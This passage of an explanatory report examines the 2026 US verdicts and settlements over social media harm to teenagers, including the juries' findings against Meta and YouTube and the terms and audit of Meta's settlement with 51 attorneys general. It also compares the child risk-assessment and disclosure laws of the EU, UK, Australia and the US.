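2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The other five were about failure to warn:

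3. Did the company know, or should it reasonably have known, that the platform was dangerous or likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions on safe use?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing her harm?

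The jury answered yes to all seven questions for both companies. Each vote was ten to two, according to Good Morning America (2026), and California requires nine votes in a civil case. A "substantial factor" need not be the only cause or even the main one, so jurors could accept that K.G.M. had a difficult home life and still find the companies liable.

None of these questions was about whether Meta or YouTube had lied or hidden research. For the third and fourth, jurors did not have to decide what the companies knew, because "should reasonably have known" was enough. A company that had never studied its users could have lost on the same questions, which matters for Snap because of the research it had not done.

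The jury came closer to a finding about what the companies knew when it considered punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. It found "clear and convincing evidence" that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*. That standard of proof is higher than "more likely than not". In California, malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, so jurors probably believed that the companies knew of the danger. But the question joined the three terms with "or", so the jury could answer yes without finding fraud.

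The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions, as the Daily Journal reported.

| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Both | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

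A payment of this size is very small for either company. The verdict mattered because it came from a test case, and thousands of other plaintiffs were making similar claims. If 1,000 of them won the same amount, the total would be $6 billion. That figure is only an illustration, since each plaintiff has to prove their own injury and another jury could easily decide differently.

### The states' trial in Oakland

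The federal trial that opened in Oakland on 18 August could have produced a second verdict on deception. By then, 29 states were suing Meta together, and the first four were due to present their claims, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). When the states first sued in 2023, Meta said it shared their commitment to teenagers' safety and had introduced more than 30 tools to support young people and their families. It also said it was disappointed that the states had not worked with companies to set clear standards for the many apps teenagers use.

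Béjar testified on the second day. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*, he told the jury that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to prioritize children's safety while publicly promoting Meta's safety practices, and that "you just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids". The remark about trust was an opinion, and the states' case depended more on the factual claim that Zuckerberg had received warnings and reassured the public anyway.

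The court never ruled on that claim, because on 26 August Meta agreed to a multibillion-dollar consent judgment with 51 attorneys general.

### Which courts found deception

Of the 2026 decisions, only the New Mexico jury's verdict addressed deception. Some news reports nonetheless described the decisions together as findings that Meta had hidden evidence of harm.

| Court | What it decided | Did it find deception or concealment? |
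|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, 24 March 2026 | Meta wilfully broke consumer protection law | Yes. It found that Meta had made false or misleading statements |
| Los Angeles jury, 25 March 2026 | Meta and YouTube were negligent and failed to warn | No. "Fraud" was one of three alternatives in the question on punitive damages |
| New Mexico judge, 6 August 2026 | Meta contributed to a public nuisance | He found Meta's disclosures inadequate and relied on the jury's verdict on deception |
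| Federal court in Oakland, August 2026 | Nothing, because the case settled during trial | No |
| D.C. Superior Court, October 2025 | Meta could not keep four documents about its lawyers' advice confidential | Not finally. The judge found reasonable grounds to suspect an improper purpose, and two California courts disagreed |

No court in these cases has found that TikTok, Snap or YouTube deceived the public about internal research. TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M. before a jury heard her case against them, and YouTube lost on negligence and failure to warn.

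### Appeals and unresolved cases

Meta appealed after the Los Angeles trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and YouTube had also appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both companies can argue that jurors were judging content that Section 230 protects. If an appeal court agreed, the damage to similar lawsuits would matter much more than the loss of the $6 million award.

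Meta has also said it will appeal in New Mexico. The five-year period for the judge's safeguards pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so the dispute could last well beyond 2031. A higher court could overturn the nuisance ruling but leave the jury's verdict in place, because the consumer protection claim depends largely on Meta's own statements. If the verdict were overturned as well, no finding of deception would remain from the 2026 trials.

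More than 1,300 school districts had sued by August 2026. Six of their lawsuits were the test cases before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. As of March, she was due to begin trying them that summer. Meta's settlement with the attorneys general did not end the districts' lawsuits. Florida filed its own federal suit against Meta in October 2023 instead of joining the other states' case.

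## What the 2026 settlements require

The settlement that ended the Oakland trial gives an outside auditor access to Meta's internal data and documents, but only Meta and the states will see most of the auditor's findings. A federal judge entered the settlement as a consent judgment on 26 August 2026, the day the parties filed it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*.

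Meta admitted no wrongdoing. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), Meta and the states told the court that their lawyers and technical experts had negotiated for more than two years, and that Meta maintained its conduct had always been reasonable and lawful. The judge had to decide whether the agreement was fair, reasonable and consistent with the law, not whether Meta had misled anyone. Both sides wanted her to approve it, so neither had a reason to point out its weaknesses.

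### The parties and the money

The 51 attorneys general represent 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Texas settled separately for $1 billion. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that New Mexico kept its separate court victories and that Florida, which is still suing, accused the others of settling for "peanuts".

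Meta will pay the 51 parties at least $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its competitors accept similar terms. Scientific American reports that Meta's own figures are higher, at roughly $12.7 billion and $5.3 billion. Meta may have included the Texas deal, which would explain most of the difference.

The guaranteed money averages about $235 million for each attorney general, but the shares vary widely. California gets about $154 million a year, according to PPC Land, while Alabama gets $117 million in total (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). States may spend the money on things such as youth mental health programmes, after-school activities and the national suicide and crisis line. For Meta, $1.2 billion a year is less than two days' revenue at its late-2025 rate.

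### What changes for teenagers

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18.

| Subject | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Set a default limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift |
| Night | Block use from midnight to 6 a.m. by default; only a parent can lift the block |
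| Notifications | Block them by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year |
| Feed | Offer a feed that is not personalised |
| Likes | Stop showing the number of likes and reactions |
| Filters | Ban filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Harmful content | Improve the tool for reporting it and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours |
| Age | Detect users under 18, and find and remove children under 13 |

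Meta had considered two of these changes years earlier. Mark Zuckerberg vetoed a ban on the filters in 2020, and few users turned on the optional setting Meta introduced in 2021 to hide likes. California describes the new rule on likes as a ban, but Scientific American describes it as a default. Even a default should hide likes for far more teenagers than the optional setting did.

The personalised feed stays on unless a teenager chooses the alternative. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, criticised this because few people use optional safety tools. According to internal Meta data that KGI cites, fewer than 2% of users adopted some of the tools, and fewer than 1% of young users in the United States were enrolled in parental supervision. The same inertia should make the time limit and the night block more effective, because few parents are likely to lift them.

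Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, pointed out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Legal limits led the New Mexico judge to leave that feature alone, but they would not have stopped Meta from agreeing to change it.

Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considered the settlement weaker than what his own state had won. The settlement's time limit is stricter, however. It allows two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, unless parents lift the limit, while New Mexico's order allows 90 hours a month. But New Mexico's order also requires Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors, and California's list of terms does not mention chatbots.

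### How the audit works

The auditor is the settlement's clearest advantage over New Mexico's order, which includes no independent monitor. Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that whistleblowers also consider the auditor a key element, though nobody thinks the arrangement is perfect.

A bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices represents the states. The committee and Meta must agree on the auditor. This prevents Meta from choosing a friendly firm on its own, but it also lets Meta reject a candidate it expects to be too aggressive.

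The auditor may question Meta's staff, examine its systems, and read raw data, internal documents and communications. Raw data matters because a company can make a figure look reassuring by choosing what to count. For example, if Meta reports that teenagers rarely exceed two hours a day, the auditor can check whether the calculation left out second accounts.

Meta does not have to hand over material covered by attorney-client privilege. If a lawyer told a researcher to remove a finding from a report, as in the District of Columbia dispute, the auditor could ask for the original but would probably not see the lawyer's advice or learn why the report had changed.

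The right of access is also meant for evaluating how Meta carries out the settlement's terms. An internal experiment on whether a new version of the time limit works would clearly be relevant. A study like Project Mercury, which tested whether people felt better after leaving Facebook, might not be, because no term requires Meta to reduce depression among its users. The auditor does not investigate past events either, so the audit will not establish why Meta ended Mercury or whether it hid the result.

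The auditor will write five reports. If a report identifies a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but does not have to adopt any remedy the auditor recommends. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the states' committee, so Meta cannot conceal a problem by arguing over the wording of a report.

The states must keep the full reports confidential, and the public gets an executive summary. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Meta detects false ages would help children get around the system, and raw data could identify users. But those reasons don't apply to most aggregate figures, such as the percentage of teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults.

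Meta's obligations last ten years, according to ComplexDiscovery, but Fortune reports that the audit lasts five. After the audit ends, the states will have much less information about whether Meta is complying, unless they negotiate an extension or go back to court.

### If an age check misses many children

Almost every protection in the settlement depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Meta has one year to build a system that distinguishes children under 13, teenagers and adults and meets set accuracy thresholds. The deadlines run from 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land, so the system is due by late August 2027.

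Suppose that in October 2027 the auditor finds that the system treats 15% of teenagers as adults, which is more than the settlement allows. In a state with 200,000 teenage users, 30,000 would have no time limit or night block, and could still use the cosmetic surgery filters.

Meta's engineers might learn of a problem first, because they run the system. The auditor could tell the states' committee that same month, but the formal finding could take much longer. There are five reports in five years, or about one a year, so a problem discovered just after one report might not appear in writing until late 2028.

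If the auditor called the problem a material weakness, Meta would have to write a corrective plan. The auditor might recommend asking more users for proof of age, and Meta could choose to adjust its software instead. But the accuracy threshold is part of a court order, so the states could ask the judge to enforce it if Meta's plan failed.

Parents would have to rely on the executive summary. It might give the 15% figure, or it might state only that Meta was correcting a weakness in its age checks. A mother could notice that Instagram still opened on her son's phone at one in the morning, but could not tell whether this was a rare mistake or had happened to 30,000 teenagers in her state.

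This is still a large improvement. Meta's 2019 findings about recommendations to groomers took almost seven years to reach a jury. Under the settlement, officials with the power to act could learn of a failed age check within weeks.

Building the system also creates a legal problem under COPPA, because Meta needs data about children under 13 to train software that recognises them. ComplexDiscovery reports that the attorneys general dealt with this by giving up their child-privacy claims over the data needed for that purpose. That is a reasonable exchange if the system works and Meta uses the data for nothing else. If the system fails, the states will have given up those claims and gained little protection for children.

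### False statements and unpublished research

The settlement prohibits Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. The California Attorney General's announcement refers to "further" statements of this kind, which implies that Meta had already made some, though Meta did not admit that.

Checking Meta's public statements is up to the states, not the auditor. If the auditor learned that 15% of teenagers were missing their protections in the same week that an executive told parents every teenager was protected, the states would have to compare the two. Enforcing the ban also requires a majority of the committee, which is four offices if all six places are filled, so a state that believes Meta has lied cannot enforce it alone.

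The ban may also not cover some of the statements that caused the most trouble in the past. Facebook's one-word answer to senators in 2020 about teenage girls and depression concerned research, not a safety feature. It is unclear from California's description whether a similar answer would violate the ban.

Meta will have to do some research on its users to carry out the settlement, but California's list of terms does not include a duty to publish that research. The list also does not mention access for outside researchers, which New Mexico's order protects. The auditor might see a new internal study of problematic use, but nothing on the list would entitle parents to see it.

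A planned research foundation, which Scientific American reports will study teenagers' well-being online, could fill part of this gap. The operative text of the consent judgment does not mention the foundation, so the court has not guaranteed it access to Meta's data. The foundation could still pay for surveys and for trials in which teenagers use social media less. But it would need Meta's help to find out what a feed showed to depressed 14-year-olds, or to change a feature for a random group of them. It would also need the right to publish without Meta's approval, a right that Allcott and the other outside academics had.

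### The payment that depends on competitors

About $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on competitors accepting "substantively equivalent obligations" towards teenagers and comparable payments. Bansal and Hendrix name the competitors as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while Meta's statement, as Scientific American reports it, mentions only TikTok and YouTube. If the condition is met, Meta must also tighten its own rules by cutting the default daily limit from two hours to one and running the night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

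Meta argues that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues offers some support, because the adults who left Instagram switched to other apps. A 15-year-old who reaches her Instagram limit at 9 p.m. can likewise open TikTok. The New Mexico judge had a related concern when he refused to restrict autoplay for Meta alone.

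The arrangement also suits Meta commercially, because it would stop competitors from attracting teenagers whom Meta has to turn away. Philip Yannella, a privacy lawyer at the firm Blank Rome, described the deal to Fortune (2026) as a way to close off "one front" in a larger legal war. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta might succeed in moving the whole industry towards strict age checks, but would not stop the many other lawsuits.

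Keller, who studies the law of online platforms, objects to the payment because she sees it as a company paying state officials a "bounty" to impose specific rules on its competitors. She has found no precedent for it. California is guaranteed about $1.54 billion and could receive up to about $2.2 billion, so roughly $660 million depends on what other companies agree to.

That money could influence the states' judgement. Suppose YouTube offered to turn off recommendations for teenagers but refused a one-hour limit. This might protect teenagers better than Meta's terms do, but if it did not count as equivalent, accepting it could cost the states money. An attorney general who rejected the offer may have good reasons to want the same rules for everyone, but it will be harder to tell whether the decision was based on those reasons or on the payment.

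### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026, the month the state's case against it was due to go to trial. The agreement has received far less attention than Meta's. Keller notes that it was filed late on a Friday afternoon at the end of summer and the official copy could not be searched.

TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million, nearly the same amount the state announced from Meta. Alabama will receive another $183.8 million, for a total of $300 million, if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

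| | Meta and 51 attorneys general | TikTok and Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | About $12 billion | $116.2 million |
| Conditional | About $5 billion | $183.8 million |
| Conditional share of the total | About 30% | About 61% |
| Condition | Competitors accept similar terms and payments | Enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok |

Meta's conditional payment rewards states for getting its competitors to accept strict terms. TikTok's conditional payment gives Alabama a reason to want other states to settle with TikTok, even if they might get better terms by going to trial. Other attorneys general should consider this incentive when Alabama recommends the deal, although it does not prove that Alabama accepted weak terms for money.

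According to Keller, TikTok's product commitments look similar to Meta's and sometimes use identical language, but are "pretty weak" in comparison. If so, an agreement like Alabama's, which TikTok would prefer other states to accept, might not meet the equivalence condition in Meta's settlement. States would then have to choose between a quick settlement with TikTok and a stricter one that could also help them collect more from Meta.

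TikTok did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the Meta settlement in August. Its agreement with Alabama is not a finding that it misled anyone.

### Whether the terms go far enough

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, gave the trial much of the credit for Meta's deal, arguing that damaging evidence in court and pending legislation in California had persuaded Zuckerberg to settle. He said the threat of "paying real money works". The timing is consistent with his account, since Meta settled within days of the start of a trial due to last into October. But negotiations had gone on for more than two years, so the evidence heard in those first days cannot be the whole explanation.

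Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns against companies' targeting of children, welcomed the auditor as a check on whether the protections work. The Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, supported the option of a feed without personalised recommendations and the rules on notifications and likes.

Meetali Jain, who directs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, thinks the settlement relies too much on parents and does too little about feeds designed to keep children on the app. Her criticism is stronger for the personalised feed, which remains the default, than for the time limit, which protects teenagers even if their parents do nothing. In a discussion on Tech Policy Press, Jain still called the deal a historic step.

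Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, was glad that an independent party would verify Meta's statements, but objected that the public would probably not see the data because the states must keep the audit reports confidential. This confidentiality is the most serious weakness if the aim is to prevent another Project Mercury. Officials can use the audits to enforce the settlement, but parents cannot use them to decide whether to allow Instagram, and scientists cannot check the auditor's conclusions.

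Arturo Béjar, who testified at the trial, warned parents and officials not to treat the settlement as an "all clear". Calvert says that settlements are compromises in which advocacy groups rarely get what they want.

### The free speech objection

Other critics think the states got too much. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning officials pressure a company into restricting speech in ways the First Amendment would not let them impose directly. Keller similarly believes that the First Amendment bars many of the child safety laws state legislators have proposed, and that settlements let governments get the same results without passing a law that someone could challenge.

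Meta agreed to the terms, but its users had no say in them. A 17-year-old who follows the news on Instagram after midnight will lose access by default, and adults may have to prove their age to see what they could see before. If a legislature had passed these rules, users could have argued against them beforehand and challenged them in court afterwards. Keller objects that the settlements give users no comparable opportunity, though she expects they could still lead to major First Amendment litigation.

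Supporters can reply that the states sued openly rather than pressuring Meta informally in private, that a judge ruled their claims deserved a trial, and that Meta had experienced lawyers and could have kept fighting. Companies often make concessions in settlements that a court might not have ordered. This is a better reply to the complaint that the states bullied Meta than to the complaint about users, who were not represented in the negotiations.

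Hinkle argues instead that by asking the court to approve the changes, Meta admitted that law enforcers have the power to regulate the design of its platforms. But a company can accept a rule to avoid an expensive trial while still believing that no court could have imposed it. Meta's appeal in New Mexico may be a better test of that power, because a judge there ordered a time limit after a trial instead of approving one that both sides had agreed to.

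The objection applies more to some terms than others. The night block and the time limit reduce what teenagers can read and post, and age checks can also burden adults. The ban on misleading statements restricts only Meta's own claims about its safety features. The audit does not stop anyone from reading or posting, so the states could have negotiated for more public reporting without adding to the restrictions that Keller and Lawfare warn about.

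## Laws that make platforms assess and report risks to children

A settlement binds only the company that signs it. Several governments have passed laws that make every large platform assess its risks or answer a regulator's questions, even if no one has sued. The European Union and the United Kingdom have the most extensive laws. Australia relies more on questions from its regulator, and US courts blocked California's attempt at such a law.

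In September 2020, Meta's researchers presented the pilot result of Project Mercury, which was that people felt better without Facebook. A lawsuit made the result public five years and two months later. We can compare these laws by asking whether a regulator would have received the result, and when, if each law had already been in force in September 2020.

| Law | When a company must assess or report | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
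|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on risks | The European Commission and a national regulator; later the public, with confidential parts removed | 6% of worldwide turnover; 1% for false or incomplete answers |
| UK Online Safety Act | Within three months of launching a service, and before any significant change | Ofcom, automatically from the largest services and otherwise on request | 10% of worldwide turnover |
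| Australian Online Safety Act | When the regulator sends a notice | The eSafety Commissioner, who publishes a summary | A$825,000 a day for not answering |
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code (blocked) | Before launching a service or feature that children are likely to use | The state attorney general, on request | $7,500 per affected child if intentional |

### The European Union's yearly assessments

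The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Under Article 34, each company must study every year how its design and recommendation software could contribute to listed harms, including harm to minors and serious damage to anyone's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable and effective steps against the risks it finds.

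Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the company has complied. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but must give it access to the relevant data. The company sends its risk report to the European Commission, the EU's executive, when the report is complete, and publishes a version within three months of receiving the audit report. The first platforms had to finish their assessments by late August 2023, and the public could read them 15 months later, in late November 2024.

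Under these rules, Meta would have had to give the Commission a new assessment by September 2021, and the public could have read it by the end of 2022. The Act covers adults' well-being too, so Mercury would have been relevant whether or not its participants were teenagers. But a company has to report only the results of its assessment, not every study behind them. Meta considered the pilot flawed and might have left it out. The Commission could then have found it only by requesting the supporting documents, which companies must keep for three years, or with the help of an auditor who knew what to look for.

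The Commission's recent cases suggest that companies have been better at naming risks than at analysing them. In November 2026 it objected to TikTok's "For You" feed, which may show a user one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary findings that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but had not properly analysed them or set appropriate safeguards. A proper analysis would include figures like YouTube's internal estimate of how often one video encouraging social comparison led to more of them.

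A fraud case illustrates the same weakness, since a regulator can receive a warning every year and still need several years to act. The risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram appeared in Meta's first four yearly assessments and remained largely unchanged, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings in December 2026, which Meta can still contest.

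The Commission has moved at about the same speed on children. It opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding on infinite scroll, autoplay and other features it considers addictive. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called that finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". The November finding on the feed came nine months later. Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that it also has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

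In July 2026 the Commission raised similar objections to Instagram and Facebook, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026)). It told Meta to change the apps or risk a heavy fine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine* (2026). That warning suggests the decision was not final. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, roughly what Meta has guaranteed the American states in a settlement. The day after the settlement, a Commission spokesman said it was now up to Meta to make the same commitments in Europe.

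### Researchers' access to data in Europe

The Digital Services Act also gives outside researchers a right to data, which American researchers lack. Article 40 lets outside researchers ask a platform for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator, which checks that the project concerns one of the risks in the Act, that the researcher is independent of commercial interests and that the data will be secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must hand over the data, though it can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security.

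The older right to public data has already caused disputes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made applying for data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. This affected research into whether minors see illegal or harmful content. Meta denied breaking the law, and TikTok said that easing its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy rules. Two months later the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

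Internal data would be far more useful for studying children. The Commission's rules say that researchers may request, for example, the results of companies' tests of new features. Mercury tested the whole of Facebook rather than a new feature, but a researcher could argue that the rules cover it too. The researcher would still have to know or guess that the experiment existed, so a right to request data is most useful when companies also have to list their studies.

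### What British companies must assess

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. A company must assess the risks to children within three months of launching a service they are likely to use, according to Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act*. It must assess the risks again before making any significant change to the service. Meta's deadline for assessing its existing services was 24 July 2025, according to a letter to Ofcom from the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a suicide prevention charity.

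Section 11 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the company, in its assessment, to count its child users by age group and judge how likely each group is to come across each kind of harmful content. It must also examine features that let adults search for or contact children, features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplay, and whether its business model raises or lowers the risks. If this law had applied to Instagram in 2019, Meta could hardly have written an adequate assessment without mentioning that Instagram was recommending teenagers to suspected groomers.

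At first, though, companies could keep these assessments to themselves. Ofcom explained in its *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that a company must complete an assessment but has to submit it only if Ofcom formally asks. The requester had asked what Meta's assessments said about WhatsApp. Ofcom held relevant information but refused to release it, because British law generally forbids the regulator to disclose what it learns about a business through its regulatory work without that business's consent. However, if a company finds content harmful to children outside the categories named in the Act, Section 11 requires it to tell Ofcom, without being asked, what kinds it found and how common they are.

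Ofcom published its *Register of categorised services* on 10 July 2026, according to Littlewood and Miah in *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*. The register places Meta's Facebook and Instagram, along with TikTok and Snapchat, in Category 1, which covers the largest services and has the strictest duties. These services must send Ofcom their assessment records and summarise the findings on risks to children in their terms of service. A British parent may therefore learn what Meta concluded, but not necessarily which studies it relied on.

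Ofcom has begun to test whether companies assess the risks of new features before launching them. In May 2026 Instagram launched Instants, a feature for sharing disappearing photos. Many users did not realise that a photo was sent as soon as they took it, according to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026). In October Ofcom opened its first investigation of Meta under the Act, to examine whether the company had properly assessed the risks before the launch (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). Meta says that Instants has safeguards and that it briefed Ofcom before the launch (Free Press Journal, *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*). Briefing Ofcom does not by itself meet the legal duty, which is to complete a suitable assessment.

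Ofcom is trying to get such information earlier by agreement with platforms. Ofcom (2026) announced in May that Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snap and YouTube would notify it when they update a risk assessment before a significant change. TikTok agreed to do so only "where required". Ofcom acknowledged that the commitment goes beyond the companies' duties under the Act, so it may be hard to enforce if a company stops notifying Ofcom.

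### When Ofcom asks questions

Ofcom can also order a company to answer specific questions. In February 2026 it asked Meta, TikTok and X how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had been exposed to harmful content. Parents cannot work out the number of users exposed from Meta's published prevalence figures.

All three companies challenged Ofcom's request in court. X said that complying would cost it millions of pounds, and Meta said the request went "beyond what is necessary or proportionate". The High Court rejected their case on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). This was more than eight months after Ofcom had made the request.

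Companies' answers to regulators are useful only if they are true. Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024 for submitting inaccurate data, according to The Next Web's *Ofcom opens a child safety investigation into TikTok*. In November 2026 it found that Meta had given inaccurate answers to five questions about business messaging, and called the breaches serious (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information*). Neither case arose under the Online Safety Act, which has tougher sanctions. A company commits a crime under the Act if it knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom false information, and a senior manager who fails to prevent this can also be liable.

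Ofcom would probably not have received the Mercury result automatically. Meta was not changing Facebook when it ran the pilot, so it would not have had to do a new assessment. Section 11 is also mainly about children and harmful content, whereas Mercury measured the effect of using Facebook at all, possibly among adults. But Ofcom could have demanded every internal study on users' mental health and received Mercury within weeks. Facebook's one-word "No" to American senators in December 2020 would have been riskier to give Ofcom, although Facebook could still have given a narrow, truthful answer to a narrow question.

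Ofcom is considering two other powers that would make it less dependent on companies' answers. It could require an audit by an outside expert, or watch remotely as a platform's algorithms and age checks operate. It also surveys children itself. In its May announcement, it reported that 73% of those aged 11 to 17 had encountered harmful content in a four-week period, little changed since the children's duties took effect in July 2025. In October it again said the measures had not "significantly" changed how many children suffer harm (William (2026), in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*). Better disclosure does not make a feed safer by itself, and 15 months is a short time in which to judge the law, but children are still encountering nearly as much harmful content as they did before companies had to assess these risks.

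### Information after a child's death

British law has a separate procedure for obtaining data about a child who has died. Molly Russell, after whom the Molly Rose Foundation is named, was 14 when she took her own life in November 2017. Almost five years passed before a coroner, the official who investigates such deaths, concluded that online content had contributed to her death.

Under section 101 of the Act, a coroner can ask Ofcom to obtain information from a platform about the child's use of it, including what the child saw and how algorithms led to it. Ofcom said in reply to an information request that it had issued four such notices by late 2024, all for a single investigation. Data may disappear before anyone asks for it, which is one reason for delay. Coroners can now have Ofcom order a company to preserve the data, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance No 46 Obtaining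 information regarding social media use* explains.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make this closer to automatic in England and Wales. A coroner will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless there will be no investigation or the child's internet use is clearly irrelevant. Most of the section containing this duty had not taken effect as of July 2026.

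This power gives a family evidence about their child that no survey or yearly report could provide. For example, a coroner might learn that a feed had recommended hundreds of posts about self-harm to the child. But each request concerns a particular death, so it would be unlikely to uncover an experiment like Mercury, and it comes too late to protect the child who died.

### Australia's notices and account ban

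Australia's eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, can order a company to report on how it is meeting the government's basic expectations for online safety. The commissioner writes the questions, the company must answer by a deadline, and the commissioner usually publishes a summary that compares several companies. In July 2024 the commissioner ordered eight companies, including Meta, Google and Snap, to report every six months for two years on how they deal with child sexual abuse material.

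Comparison makes evasive answers easier to notice. If Snap can state how quickly it responds to reports and another company cannot, the public can ask why. In 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about child sexual abuse. X challenged the notice, arguing that it was addressed to Twitter, a company that no longer existed after a merger. The Federal Court rejected that argument in 2024, and X lost an appeal in 2025. The dispute lasted more than two years, although the fine was tiny for a company of X's size.

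As in Britain, the Australian regulator, eSafety, would have learned of the Mercury result only if it had asked a question that covered it. Questions about abuse material alone would not have revealed it. If eSafety had asked about research on mental health, it could have had the result within a few months and published at least part of it.

Australia has also stopped relying on companies to make their services safe for younger teenagers. Since 10 December 2025, ten major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, or face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents cannot be fined. By mid-January the platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. The total exceeds the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15 because many had several accounts.

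Yet the early survey by Barnes and colleagues found that most under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Both results can be true if children opened new accounts, kept accounts the platforms missed, or used the platforms without logging in. A parent who wants to know whether the ban works needs the survey, because the number of removed accounts only measures what companies did.

Britain plans a similar ban from spring 2027. The Next Web suggests the ban could make much of what Ofcom is now investigating irrelevant. Risk assessments would still matter for 16- and 17-year-olds, and for younger children who get around the ban. An account ban also does not reveal what a company's researchers have found.

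### The American proposals

The main federal proposal is the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. A House version introduced that December left out the Senate bill's duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors.

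Under the Senate version, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users in the United States would have to publish a yearly report on foreseeable risks to minors, based on an independent audit. If that had been law in 2020, the Mercury result could have become public by late 2021, but as in Europe, this would have depended on whether the auditor found the experiment and thought a study of Facebook users in general was relevant to minors.

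California went further in its Age-Appropriate Design Code, which the legislature passed in 2022. Before offering a new service or feature that children were likely to use, a company had to assess in writing whether the design could harm them. The assessment had to cover harmful content, contact with dangerous adults, algorithms, and features that extend use, such as autoplay and notifications. The company also had to write a plan, with a timeline, to reduce any risks before children gained access. It had to review the assessment every two years and give it to the attorney general within five business days of a written request, but the assessment would have remained confidential.

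This procedure was well suited to Meta's decisions about cosmetic surgery filters and private accounts, because Meta had warnings before it acted. It was less suited to the Mercury experiment, which was not about a new feature. The attorney general might have seen the Mercury result in an assessment of Facebook's existing design, if Meta had included it and the attorney general had asked. But courts blocked the code before it was due to take effect in July 2024.

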